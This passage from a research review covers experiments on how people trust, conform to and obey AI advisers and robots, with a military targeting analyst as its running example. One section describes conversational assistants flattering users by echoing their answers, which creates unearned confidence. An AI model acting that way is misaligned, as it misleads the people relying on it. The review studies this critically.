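Participants also couldn't look at the symbol again, so they had to rely on their memory or the machine. The experiments therefore don't measure how many people would have deferred if they could have checked, as the analyst can. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military threat detection and was not particularly stressful, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise, such as soldiers and police.

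### A voice that signals doubt

A humanlike cue can also carry information. If a colleague says "it's a launcher?" with a rising voice, the listener knows to look again. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) tested this idea experimentally in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. In their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM), trust is a person's confidence that she can predict when the machine will fail. That confidence grows each time the machine does what she expected and falls each time it surprises her. The model predicts that a humanlike cue will improve calibration only if it helps her anticipate errors. A face or a pleasant voice should not help by itself, because it gives her no information about when the machine will be wrong.

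Carter and colleagues had 98 Australian undergraduates identify 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope, and analysed the results of 93. An aid called SAM named each ship's class and heading. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. SAM appeared to some students as a humanoid robot and to others as a camera lens. It spoke in a monotone, in a voice that rose and fell at random, or in a voice that sounded questioning about whichever part of its answer was wrong and firm about the rest. Students accepted or rejected each answer and learned at once whether they had been right.

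The researchers measured calibration with d-prime, a statistic that is zero when people accept right and wrong advice equally often and rises as they get better at telling the two apart. It averaged 4.54 with meaningful inflections, 2.16 with random inflections and 2.06 with the monotone. Students rated both inflected voices as more humanlike than the monotone, so sounding human was not enough to improve their calibration. The robot image had no clear effect on d-prime, on trust or on students' confidence in the advice they accepted.

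The experiment supports the claim about information more strongly than the claim about appearance. Students who saw the robot image did not rate SAM as more humanlike than students who saw the lens did, so the image may have failed as a cue. But 17 other people who saw both images rated the robot as much more humanlike. People may need to compare a face with something else before they notice how human it looks, and an operator who sees only one version of a system can't make that comparison.

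The meaningful voice also had advantages that no real system would offer. Only the students who heard it practised telling its two inflections apart beforehand. It sounded doubtful only when SAM was wrong and confident only when SAM was right. Since there were only two classes of ship, doubt about one class meant the answer was the other. A written "unsure" might have worked just as well, and HATEM predicts that any medium will do if it conveys the likelihood of error. With a chat assistant, the worry is that its sentences will be fluent and confident whether its answers are right or wrong. Like SAM's random inflections, such sentences are humanlike but useless for predicting errors.

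Older research on appearance supports the same conclusion. Carter and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 25 studies, published from 1996 to 2005, on software with humanlike faces. Having a face explained about 2 percent of the variation in the trust people reported and about 2 percent of the variation in their behavior. Later studies had mixed results. Young users trusted a medical app more when it showed a photograph of a young doctor, but older users did not. Humanlike features did not increase reliance on a simulated bomb-disposal robot. When effects appeared, they were usually in what people reported rather than in their behavior.

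### The same advice from a person, a robot and a computer

Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, found that people did not follow humans more than machines. If people followed machines because they seem human, we would expect them to follow real humans even more. The 75 participants estimated the distance between two dots that flashed on a touchscreen, then saw a partner's estimate and could move their own towards it. One algorithm produced all the partners' estimates, but 25 people thought their partner was another participant, 25 thought it was a humanoid robot called iCub, and 25 thought it was a computer.

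The average weight of advice was 0.35 for the robot, 0.26 for the computer and 0.23 for the human. The robot's advantage was largest at the start and shrank as people saw more estimates, which suggests that it came from their prior assumptions about robots.

It is hard to say which cue produced the advantage. Participants with the robot partner had met it before the task. It had turned towards them, greeted them aloud, waved, followed their faces with its gaze and told them they would play a game together. The other participants had met no partner. Nobody could see a partner during the task, so any effect of iCub's body or voice had to depend on what participants remembered and expected. They may have liked the robot, or assumed a machine with eyes and a precise arm would be good at judging distances.

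All three groups used the advice too little. The partner's average error was half of theirs, so if the errors were independent and unbiased, the best weight on its advice would have been about 0.8, more than twice the weight participants gave even the robot. But participants rated their own accuracy slightly above the partner's. In the drone task, people rated a useless machine above themselves and followed it too much. In both experiments, people misjudged whether they or the machine was better, and their reliance erred in the same direction as their beliefs, whatever the machine looked like.

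Zonca and colleagues also compared how much weight people gave a partner's estimates with how accurate they thought the partner was. The two were related when the partner was a robot or a computer, but not when the partner was human. The researchers infer that social norms affect how people treat each other's estimates, while reliance on a machine depends on how competent people think it is.

### Does it matter whether people see a mind?

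Psychologists distinguish two dimensions of perceived mind, agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). Only agency is an obvious reason to take a machine's advice.

In *Mind in the Machine*, Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues (2018) tried to vary how capable a robot seemed separately from how much feeling it showed. They had 49 students make choices with Cozmo, a small toy-like robot that could show emotions on its face. In one task the choices were matters of taste, such as which colour of garment they preferred, and in the other they had a right answer, such as which price tag showed the larger discount. Cozmo disagreed with seven of the ten choices in each task. When it showed more feeling, students changed their minds more often about matters of taste, but not about discounts. In a further analysis that adjusted for students' prior expectations of robots,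 the version of Cozmo designed to seem capable influenced discount choices more when it showed little feeling.

The pattern is plausible, since a lively display of emotion has no bearing on arithmetic, but the evidence for it is weak. Students rated Cozmo's agency about equally whether the version was meant to show more or less of it, so the researchers had failed to vary it. The statistics reported for the main analysis don't match a sample of 49 students, and the further analysis covered only 34.

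*Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022) examines a related belief, about whether a robot is a tool or a teammate. In the experiment, 118 participants rated their trust in a security robot's threat assessments of 24 simulated city scenes. The researchers told half of them that the robot used sensors to detect things like weapons, and the other half that it read psychological cues such as facial expressions. Participants trusted the robot's assessment more when it matched the danger signs they could see, so they were still using their own judgment. Their general attitudes to robots predicted their trust better when they were told the robot read people, which suggests that trust depends more on the individual user when a robot is said to understand people. The experiment measured how much participants said they trusted the robot, not whether they relied on it.

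How people talk about a machine is not a reliable guide to whether they trust it. In one simulated aircraft reconnaissance task, 44 people worked in pairs with a synthetic pilot. Talking about the pilot as a person was not associated with trusting it more or rating it as more humanlike, so an operator who calls targeting software "he" may just find that easier to say. Those who talked about the pilot as an object did tend to trust it less. Neither way of talking was related to how well the team performed.

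### Experiments with chatbots

The largest test of humanlike design in chatbots found no overall effect on trust. In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries chat with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The most humanlike version had a name, a human emoji, informal language, uneven response times and a warm manner that included follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. All participants knew they were talking to a machine. Afterwards, they could entrust up to 100 points to it in a game with real incentives.

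People rated the version designed to be most humanlike as more humanlike, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and sent it more messages. But they entrusted almost the same number of points to it, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a very small difference. They also did not rate it as more competent or intelligent, which the researchers think may explain why they did not entrust more points to it. The design seemed to raise self-reported trust in Brazil, while a version with the humanlike style but not the warmth lowered it in Japan. The researchers treat these differences as exploratory because only about 100 people per country used each version.

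The conversations were about everyday topics such as food, and the chatbot gave no advice for anyone to accept or reject. Trusting a chatbot with points after such a conversation is very different from trusting its reading of a heat signature. The researchers also did the work at Google Research, and Google sells chatbots of this kind.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) comes closer to the analyst's situation. Online workers in Japan predicted people's incomes, whether offenders would reoffend, and whether someone would want to see a date again, then received advice from three AI advisers at once. In one version, the advisers had names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. A separate check confirmed that people saw these advisers as more humanlike and as having intentions. For incomes, the switch rate was 63 percent with the humanlike advisers and 64 percent with the plain ones.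 The rates were 41 and 40 percent for reoffending, and 52 and 45 percent for dates. None of these differences was statistically significant.

With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to detect an effect the size of the one in the drone task. The seven-point difference in the dating predictions has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. The plain-adviser group also came from an earlier study, not from the same random assignment. Given these results, a large effect of names and faces is unlikely in the income and reoffending tasks, but a modest one is possible.

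However, some evidence suggests that humanlike behavior can increase trust in a machine. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), users' trust in a chatbot rose, and the researchers think this was partly because many users found it warm and attentive. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a robot that made a mistake and then reacted with humanlike emotion to be more trustworthy than a neutral robot that made no mistake. Both findings concern what people felt or reported. They show that warmth can improve a machine's reputation, which may affect whether people consult it, but they don't show that people adopt more of its wrong answers.

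### What happens when the machine agrees?

Most of this research concerns cases where the machine disagrees with people, because a changed answer is easy to count. But the machine's agreement can change how confident people are in their answer. In both of Holbrook's experiments, people who kept their identification after the machine agreed became about 16 points more confident on the 100-point scale. Those who thought the machine more intelligent gained more. The machine's agreement was as random as its disagreement, so the extra confidence had no basis.

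Disagreement had a smaller effect on people who stood by their answer. They lost 9.5 points of confidence in the first experiment and 8.4 in the second. Their loss was larger when they disagreed with the humanoid (10.6 points) than with the text box (7.1). People who gave way gained more confidence with the text box (6.8 points) than with the humanoid (2.6). Perhaps a machine that looks disappointed makes people less comfortable disagreeing without making its answer more convincing, but the experiment did not test this.

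Unearned confidence matters in a headquarters because commanders act on it. The commander may ask for another drone pass if the analyst reports "tanker, fairly sure", but may skip it if she reports "tanker, confirmed by the assistant". In that case, the log will contain no sign that the machine influenced anything.

The more likely the assistant is to disagree when she is wrong, the more its agreement should reassure her. Suppose that she identifies 80 percent of vehicles correctly, and that an independent assistant identifies 90 percent correctly, when the only options are tanker and launcher. When they agree, they are right 97 percent of the time. If the assistant instead endorses whatever she types, its agreement adds no information, and she is still right 80 percent of the time. If it echoes her in half of the cases and judges independently in the rest, they are right 87 percent of the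 time when they agree, though her screen could show the same reply in all three cases.

Conversational models can behave like the echoing assistant, because agreeing with the user makes conversation pleasant. Holbrook and colleagues did not test such a model. Their robot agreed only half the time, and people still took its agreement as confirmation. An assistant that agreed more often would give them more agreement to take as confirmation, at least until they noticed the pattern. The analyst in the brigade headquarters would be exposed to this, because she typed her own reading of the truck before the assistant gave one.

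## Can machines put social pressure on a group?

Machines can change the answers people give in a group, mostly because people think the machines may be right and seldom because they fear standing out. In experiments, adults who could see the right answer for themselves gave in to a group of people but usually not to a group of robots. A machine can also harm a group's judgment without social pressure. If everyone consults the same system, they can all make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation.

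None of the experiments in this section tested a military group. Most participants were students, schoolchildren, paid volunteers or online workers. The participants most similar to soldiers were professional pilots in simulated flights.

### Asch's experiment

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch seated a student among several actors and showed the group a line beside three others. Each person said aloud which of the three matched it in length. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the actors all named the same wrong line before the student answered. People working alone get about 99 percent of these comparisons right, but the students gave the wrong answer in about a third of those 12 rounds. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) reports the figure as 32 percent, and *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) gives 37 percent. About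 a quarter of the students never went along with the actors.

Because the right line was obvious, the actors' answers gave students little reason to doubt what they saw. Students who repeated the wrong answer were therefore probably trying not to stand out, which is normative conformity. Informational conformity should matter more when the lines are harder to tell apart, and people do conform more in that case. Asch's variations also suggest that the students felt social pressure. They conformed less when they wrote their answers privately, and far less when even one actor disagreed with the others, whether or not that actor was right.

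The two kinds of conformity are still hard to separate completely. A student who hears everyone else name the same line may wonder whether he has misunderstood the question. A better test is to compare people's public answers with the ones they write in private, because the group can't disapprove of answers it doesn't hear.

### Robots in place of the actors

In *A peer pressure experiment* (2014), Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues replaced the actors with four humanoid robots that wore different outfits and spoke with recorded human voices. Participants went along with a group of people but not with the robots, whether the lines were easy or hard to tell apart. Salomons and colleagues report that a similar test with verb tenses also found no conformity to robots. Masahiro Shiomi and Norihiro Hagita found no significant conformity in a line task either, even when the robots glanced at one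 another before answering.

Vollmer and colleagues tested 60 adults in England. Twenty answered alone, 20 sat with three human actors, and 20 sat with three small humanoid robots. Wrong answers from the actors made people less accurate, and 83 percent of the mistakes people made alongside the actors matched the actors' answers. Random mistakes would have matched about half of the time, because each round had two wrong lines. The robots had no detectable effect. An experiment with 20 people per group could miss a small effect, but the adults with the robots were, if anything, slightly more accurate than those who answered alone.

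Children responded differently. Of 43 pupils aged seven to nine, those who sat with the robots were less accurate than those who answered alone, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong. In those rounds, 74 percent of these children's mistakes matched the robots' answer. The children may have been deferring to the adult experimenter who had included the robots in the task. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that robots usually belong to someone and may pass on that person's social pressure. In a headquarters, the robots would belong to the command and may pass on its pressure.

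In an experiment by Salomons and colleagues, adults did conform to robots when no answer was clearly right. Each participant played a card game with three snowman-shaped toy robots 15 centimetres tall. In each of 20 rounds, the players heard a word, such as "irony", and chose which of six whimsical drawings fitted it best. A screen then showed how many players had chosen each card, and players could change their choice before it showed everyone's final answers by name. In six rounds, all three robots chose a plausible card that the participant had not chosen. Participants changed to the robots' card in 29 percent of these rounds, while people who couldn't see the robots' first choices changed their answers in 6 percent. Each group had only 15 people.

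Most of this conformity looks informational. When the researchers asked participants why they had changed their answers, 69 percent said the robots were cleverer or a majority was more likely to be right, and nobody mentioned peer pressure. In the round for the word "control", every participant chose the drawing of a hand holding a tornado, and nobody switched. Participants also learned from the robots' mistakes. They followed the robots again in 55 percent of the next such rounds if doing so had led to a right answer, but in only 29 percent if it had led to a wrong one.

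Participants also showed signs of normative conformity. They rated the pressure to change higher than people who couldn't see the robots' first choices did, and those who felt more pressure changed more often. Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues later ran a game with 63 participants and concluded in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* that robots cause both kinds of conformity.

### Why do the results differ?

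*Adults still can't resist* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that adults conform to a robot even in Asch's line task. The group in this experiment had a single robot among several people, and the people could have supplied much of the pressure, which may explain why the result seems to contradict Vollmer's. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a robot can be part of a majority that people conform to, but it doesn't show that a group made up only of robots would have the same effect.

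A headquarters with six officers and one assistant resembles the group in Qin's study more than the one in Vollmer's. Qin and colleagues also found that people conformed less to the majority when a robot disagreed with it, whether the robot's answer was right or wrong. People were more accurate only when the robot was right, and a human dissenter who gave the right answer helped more.

*Investigating Conformity and the Role of Personality in a Visual Decision Task* (2022) also found that people conformed to robots in an Asch task, and that their scores for openness, a personality trait, helped predict who conformed. This result is harder to interpret because the study had only one condition and couldn't compare people's errors with those they would have made alone.

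Salomons and colleagues think people decide whether to conform by weighing what they can see for themselves against how far they trust the group's ability. In the line task, participants could see the answer and had no particular reason to trust a robot's eyesight. In the card game, they had only a hunch, and they could see that the robots were sometimes right. This is a better explanation than the one suggested by some researchers who found no conformity, that their robots were not humanlike enough. That can't be the main reason, because the toy robots in the card game looked much less like people than Brandstetter's humanoids did.

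Brandstetter's results with harder lines are a problem for this account, since uncertainty alone didn't make people follow the robots. Perhaps people must both doubt themselves and believe the machine could know better. The analyst looking at a covered truck may well meet both conditions, since the load is hidden and the assistant claims to have read a heat signature.

### Several AI advisers at once

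People can face a majority of machines even with no robots present, if they ask several AI systems the same question. *More Isn't Always Better* tested this with online workers who made 50 yes-or-no predictions with help from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was right 70 percent of the time. Three advisers made people more accurate than one in two of the three tasks, but five brought no further gain. How often people switched their answers depended heavily on whether the advisers agreed and barely on how many there were.

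| Prediction | Switch rate when all five advisers agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenting adviser significantly reduced how often people switched their answers when predicting reoffending and dating, but not income. This looks like Asch's result, but it may have a simpler cause. Unanimous panels were usually more accurate than divided ones, so people had good reason to follow them more. Following a unanimous panel did harm when it was wrong. When all three advisers were wrong about an income, people who had first predicted it correctly kept their answer in only 21 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent when one of the three dissented from a wrong majority.

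Few people seem to have felt pressured. Average ratings of pressure stayed below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and people who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only 2 of the 12 groups. One of these groups had advisers with faces, names and a conversational tone, and a participant in it complained that an adviser called William was "a bit pushy". Humanlike cues may therefore add pressure for some people, but they had no significant effect on switching or on the average accuracy of final answers.

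A machine can also influence people by being persuaded itself. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 online participants chatted with an AI that urged them to eat better. For three quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener. Yuu was sceptical at first, then either was persuaded in the third exchange or stayed unconvinced.

Participants' attitudes changed most when Yuu chatted with them beforehand and was then persuaded. On a five-point scale, their average shift was 0.63 points larger than when Yuu chatted with them but stayed unconvinced. It was only about 0.27 points larger than without Yuu, a difference that was not statistically significant. When there was no friendly chat, attitudes shifted no more with a persuaded Yuu than without Yuu. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that a doubting machine reduces attitude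 change than that an agreeing one increases it. It measured how people said they would like to eat rather than what they ate.

### Saying one thing and writing another

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) compared public and private answers directly. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants answered on a video call with six actors, who gave unpopular answers to 12 of the dilemmas. Others heard the same answers from a synthetic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI. For some of them, the voice added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. Everyone who heard these answers replied aloud and filled in a private form.

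With the human group, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from what participants wrote down. The figure was 2.6 percent with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 percent with the AI that didn't. People evidently told the group things they did not believe, as normative conformity predicts, but hardly ever did so with the AI. One participant explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

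Venerina and colleagues also conclude that the AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the human majority did, while the AI without reasons swayed them less. This claim is less secure because they counted a smaller deviation from a control group's answers as more conformity. The actors and the AI contradicted the control group's usual answers, so a smaller deviation should mean less conformity. Either the paper describes the measure wrongly or the conclusion is mistaken. The gap between spoken and written answers does not depend on this measure.

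If the result about reasons holds, social pressure may not be the cause. An argument can change someone's mind regardless of who makes it, and several participants said the AI knew more about ethics than they did. A chat assistant nearly always gives reasons, so it resembles the more persuasive version of the AI. Its users may come to believe the view they repeat, in which case a private vote would not reveal any hidden disagreement.

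### Who speaks and who feels included

A machine can change how people treat one another without giving an opinion on the decision. *Teamwork in human-machine teaming* (Funke, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) summarises an experiment by Sarah Sebo and colleagues in which a robot made supportive remarks to people whom the rest of the group regarded as outsiders. The outsiders then took a larger part in the task and felt safer and more included. But the other members gave them fewer backchannels, which are signals such as "mm-hm" that show someone is listening. Perhaps they left the encouragement to the robot, though other explanations are possible.

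In a headquarters, a spoken assistant that responded to a junior analyst's remark might help her be heard, while one that always answered the most talkative officer might make it harder. A text assistant on one person's screen has less opportunity to influence who is heard. Another experiment that Funke and colleagues describe found that people treated members of their own group better than outsiders, and that this extended to machines. A staff that thinks of its assistant as a member of the group might therefore take the assistant's side too readily against an analyst from another unit. Both of these applications to military staffs are guesses. The editorial, which comes partly from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, called research on whether human teamwork carries over to machines "still nascent" in 2022.

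### Do two people catch more of a machine's errors?

Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues tested whether a second person would catch what the first missed when using an automated aid. In a simulated flight task, two-person crews of students were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid did not announce and to follow its wrong recommendations. Mosier and her colleagues again found that a second crew member made little difference in simulated flights with professional pilots.

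This is surprising, because two careful people should catch more errors than one. If each independently catches 80 percent of the machine's errors, together they catch 96 percent. But if each relaxes because the other is watching and catches only 55 percent, together they catch about 80 percent, no more than one careful person. The crews' error rates are consistent with this kind of social loafing, but also with both members relying on the same aid. When the aid gives no alert, neither has a prompt to look, so they could miss the same events even if neither was making less effort.

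People may also relax when the colleague is a machine, as Johnson expects soldiers to do. Suppose an analyst spots 80 percent of approaching civilian vehicles when she watches closely, an automated detector spots 90 percent, and their misses are independent. If she keeps watching closely, together they miss only 2 percent. If she relies on the detector and her own rate falls to 30 percent, they miss 7 percent, still far less than the 20 percent she would miss by watching closely alone.

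If dust cuts the detector's rate to 20 percent and she is still relaxed, she and the detector together miss 56 percent of the vehicles, nearly three times as many as she would miss alone if she were paying attention.

### Why opinions from the same model are not independent

People's agreement is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. Suppose three analysts identify trucks as launchers or tankers, and headquarters accepts the majority view. Each analyst is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The analysts then get an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time. When it disagrees with an analyst, that analyst switches to its answer half the time, whether or not the analyst was right.

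| Arrangement | Each analyst right | Majority right | All three wrong, per 1,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 80% | 89.6% | 8 |
| Three assistants with independent errors | 85% | 93.9% | about 3 |
| One shared assistant | 85% | 91.0% | about 23 |
| One shared assistant, always followed | 90% | 90.0% | 100 |

Sharing one assistant makes each analyst and the majority more accurate, but all three analysts are wrong together nearly three times as often. When the assistant is wrong, which happens for 100 trucks in 1,000, each analyst has a 60 percent chance of being wrong too. All three are wrong for 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 of those trucks, or about 22. The other trucks that all three get wrong are ones the assistant got right.

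A commander who treats unanimity as proof would be worse off with the shared assistant. When the three analysts agree, they are right 98.5 percent of the time without the assistant and 96.7 percent of the time after consulting it, even though each analyst is more accurate with it. They also agree with one another more often after consulting it.

Real analysts are less independent than those in the example, because they watch the same video and have often had the same training. A shared chatbot may answer differently depending on how each person words the question, which would make its errors overlap less. Buying assistants from three companies should also reduce the overlap, but by less than the second row of the table suggests if the models learned from overlapping text. The advisers in *More Isn't Always Better* had a similar weakness. Participants saw them as separate advisers, but they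 were simple statistical models fitted to the same 500 cases.

A shared assistant could also lead to social pressure that it can't exert by itself. Suppose a fourth analyst has not consulted it and thinks the truck is a tanker. She hears three colleagues say "launcher" and doesn't know that all three got the idea from the same reply. She may take them for three separate sources, or she may not want to be the only one who disagrees. Venerina's participants often told a human group what it wanted to hear but wrote something else in private, so she might say "launcher" too. The commander would then count four opinions, even though three came from the same machine and the fourth analyst agreed only for fear of standing out. This scenario combines results from separate civilian experiments, none of which tested the whole sequence.

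## Does rank give a machine authority?

Giving a machine a rank does not seem to make people follow it more. In a small experiment with military ranks, civilians accepted fewer recommendations from agents marked as their superiors than from agents marked as their subordinates. People obey robots that give orders, though usually less than they obey a person. In a headquarters, a machine is more likely to gain authority from officers who adopt its output and procedures that make disagreement awkward. The closest evidence for this comes from airline cockpits rather than military AI.

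### Rank, expertise and endorsement

People might defer to a machine because of its rank or role, because they think it is an expert, or because a commander or a procedure backs it. If the headquarters labels the analyst's assistant "Senior Targeting Officer", it gives the software a rank. If the analyst has heard that the assistant identifies 90 percent of vehicles correctly, she may defer to its expertise. If standing orders require her to report its answer unless she can justify another, the assistant has the command's backing.

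Of the reasons to defer to a machine, only rank seems to require that the machine be humanlike. A depth gauge can be more accurate than a sailor's guess, and a checklist can have the captain's backing, but neither can outrank anyone. The analyst could feel outranked by software only if she saw it as something that can hold a position above her. If the assistant's authority comes from standing orders, it would have the same authority without its name and polite sentences.

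Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that machines have mainly expert power, since nobody yet reports to an artificial supervisor. People let the machine perform a function because it knows something they don't or can do something they can't. He adds that people who work with a system rarely have the expertise to audit its output, and that an inexperienced leader may defer more than a veteran.

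His best example, however, is closer to endorsement. A cashier told his mother that a paperback cost over a thousand dollars. When his mother said this was absurd, the cashier shrugged and pointed to the monitor. The cashier's job was to scan the book and report the price, and nobody had asked her to judge whether it made sense, so she could have reported it without thinking the till was an expert on books.

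### An air-traffic game with ranked agents

In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, Gall and Stanton (2024) tested whether people treat a machine's rank as they would a person's. They recruited Australian civilians through Facebook, and 31 completed the experiment. In each of 24 rounds, participants had 40 seconds to guide up to eight aircraft to a landing strip while avoiding collisions and a zone of enemy fire. An AI teammate suggested routes. Participants could accept a suggestion, reject it, ignore it or steer the aircraft themselves.

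Every participant held a rank of two stars. The teammate had one, two or three stars, which made it a subordinate, a peer or a superior. Before each round, it appeared either as a man in an army-green shirt, who said he was there to help the mission succeed, or as a silent machine. All the teammates made errors at the same rate.

In Gall and Stanton's study, the odds that participants accepted a recommendation were 1.53 times as high when it came from a humanlike subordinate as when it came from a humanlike superior. If people accepted 20 percent of the superior's recommendations, for example, they would accept about 28 percent of the subordinate's. Participants accepted 1,688 recommendations in all, about 21 percent of the total. Gall and Stanton had expected the superior to be more persuasive, because soldiers often trust a senior officer's rank before they know the officer.

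Rank had a similar effect on the machinelike teammates. The odds of acceptance were 1.68 times as high for the subordinate as for the superior, and 1.86 times as high for the peer. Humanlike cues seemed to increase acceptance, since people accepted more from the humanlike superior than from the machinelike one. But an earlier study that Gall and Stanton cite used the same simulation and found that making an agent more humanlike had no significant effect on trust.

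After each round, participants rated how far they blamed the teammate for errors and problems, on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the averages across all rounds:

| Teammate's rank | Humanlike | Machinelike |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| Peer | 3.25 | 3.01 |
| Subordinate | 2.93 | 3.22 |

People blamed the humanlike superior more than the humanlike subordinate, by 0.62 points overall and 0.92 points in hard rounds. Rank did not significantly affect how much they blamed the machinelike teammates. Gall and Stanton conclude that people took more of the blame themselves when they worked with a humanlike subordinate. But they measured only how much people blamed the teammate, and someone who excuses her teammate may think the round was too hard rather than blame herself. Their conclusion does fit two earlier studies they describe, by Hinds, Roberts and Jones and by Lei and Rau, in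 which people felt or took more responsibility for failures when the robot was a subordinate or peer than when it was a supervisor.

It isn't clear that participants took the ranks seriously. When they rated whether each teammate was a leader or a follower, the averages for all six fell between 3.75 and 3.95 out of 7. Gall and Stanton therefore urge caution about every finding on rank. They suspect that people were rating how the teammate had performed, though some comments show that people had noticed the ranks. One participant "started trusting based on the ranking but evolved to trust based on the situation".

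The analysis has other weaknesses. The 31 participants made over 8,000 decisions, about 264 each, and the regression seems to treat these as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Hard rounds, in which people accepted far fewer suggestions, were also unevenly spread across ranks. The humanlike teammates differed in hair and eye colour as well as in stars, but this can't fully explain why people followed the superior less than the others, because they did the same with the machinelike teammates, which differed only in their stars.

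A higher rank might reduce trust among people who don't believe they should accept instructions from those above them. Gall and Stanton point out that their participants scored low on this belief, which is called power distance. Soldiers, who work in a hierarchy every day, might react differently. The three stars might also have led people to expect better advice than they got, since the teammate made as many mistakes as a one-star agent would. Several participants who blamed the superiors said they had "expected more". The three-star teammate also couldn't promote or punish anyone in the 40-second game, so the experiment tests only the symbol of rank and not the power that goes with it.

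*Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021) describes an experiment in which a robot did have some power. The robot tried to change people's answers in difficult attention and memory tasks, and it controlled either rewards or penalties. It was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority, and more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the robot ran the experiment for half of the 32 participants and assisted a person who was in charge for the other half. A chat assistant in a headquarters is much more like the robot that assisted.

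### Do people obey robots that give orders?

People may obey an order they think is wrong, so obedience is not the same as deference. Experiments on obedience measure whether a robot can get people to act against their wishes, but provide little evidence of what those people believe.

Most of these experiments adapt Stanley Milgram's work from the 1960s. Milgram's participants thought they were giving another person increasingly strong electric shocks, and an experimenter told them to continue when they hesitated. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined data from 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6 percent continued to the maximum of 450 volts. How far people went depended partly on how legitimate and directive the experimenter was.

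In 2023, Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński replaced the experimenter with a robot in a version of Milgram's obedience experiment. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 20 people took orders from the robot and 20 from a professor. For ethical reasons, the shocks stopped at the tenth button, a supposed 150 volts. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten buttons.

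This doesn't show that a robot has as much authority as a professor. With 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a 15-percentage-point difference. Also, nearly everyone in these Polish experiments goes to 150 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, report that 36 of 40 people did so in their standard version. A human might still have more authority at higher voltages, where more people refuse, but researchers can no longer test that.

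When the task is boring instead of cruel, people obey a human more than a robot. In *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), James Young, Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba describe asking people to rename computer files for 80 minutes. The experimenter was either an actor in a lab coat or a 58-centimetre robot with a childlike voice. Participants knew that they could leave at any time, but when they tried to, the experimenter urged them to continue, in up to four increasingly insistent steps. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises, and some carried on even though they suspected it was broken.

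In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap between human and robot. Their participants worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot.

In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) used a more military task and tested both civilians and cadets. Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles, and a coach called Alex told them how many they had found. They were told to practise until they felt ready for a test, but there was no test. Each time they asked to move on, Alex urged them to keep practising, up to four times. The fourth time, Alex said it was "absolutely essential" to continue. The researchers measured how long people kept practising between their first request to move on and their fifth.

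The table compares the results of the four projects. The times for the radar task are averages over all the robots in each study.

| Task and measure | Human in charge | Robot in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming files, share who lasted 80 minutes | 86% | 46% |
| Tedious work, share who obeyed | 75% | 63% |
| Shocks up to 150 volts, share who pressed every button | 90% | 90% |
| Radar images, extra practice by 60 civilians | 21.5 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
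| Radar images, extra practice by 91 cadets | 27.6 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

The cadets attended the US Air Force Academy and had completed boot camp and initial military training. Haring and colleagues had expected them to comply more than civilians, but the cadets gave the robots about as much extra time as civilians did. Unlike the robots, the human coach had real seniority, because she was a fourth-year cadet and most participants were in their first year. The result suggests that training in obedience doesn't automatically transfer to machines, but it doesn't show what cadets would do if an officer ordered them to follow one.

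Making the robot more humanlike did not increase obedience in either group. Cadets practised for 11.4 minutes with a modified robot vacuum cleaner, 8.8 with a small humanoid and 7.8 with a humanoid about six feet tall, but these differences were not statistically significant. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) likewise found no effect of the robot's body on how many people continued a tedious task. About half continued under a robot's direction, and the researchers suggest that a robot's perceived authority may matter more than its form.

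Some of this obedience may have been sensible, since the radar task was hard and more practice was reasonable advice. Haring and colleagues also did not test a group without a coach, and a written message on the screen might have kept people practising just as long.

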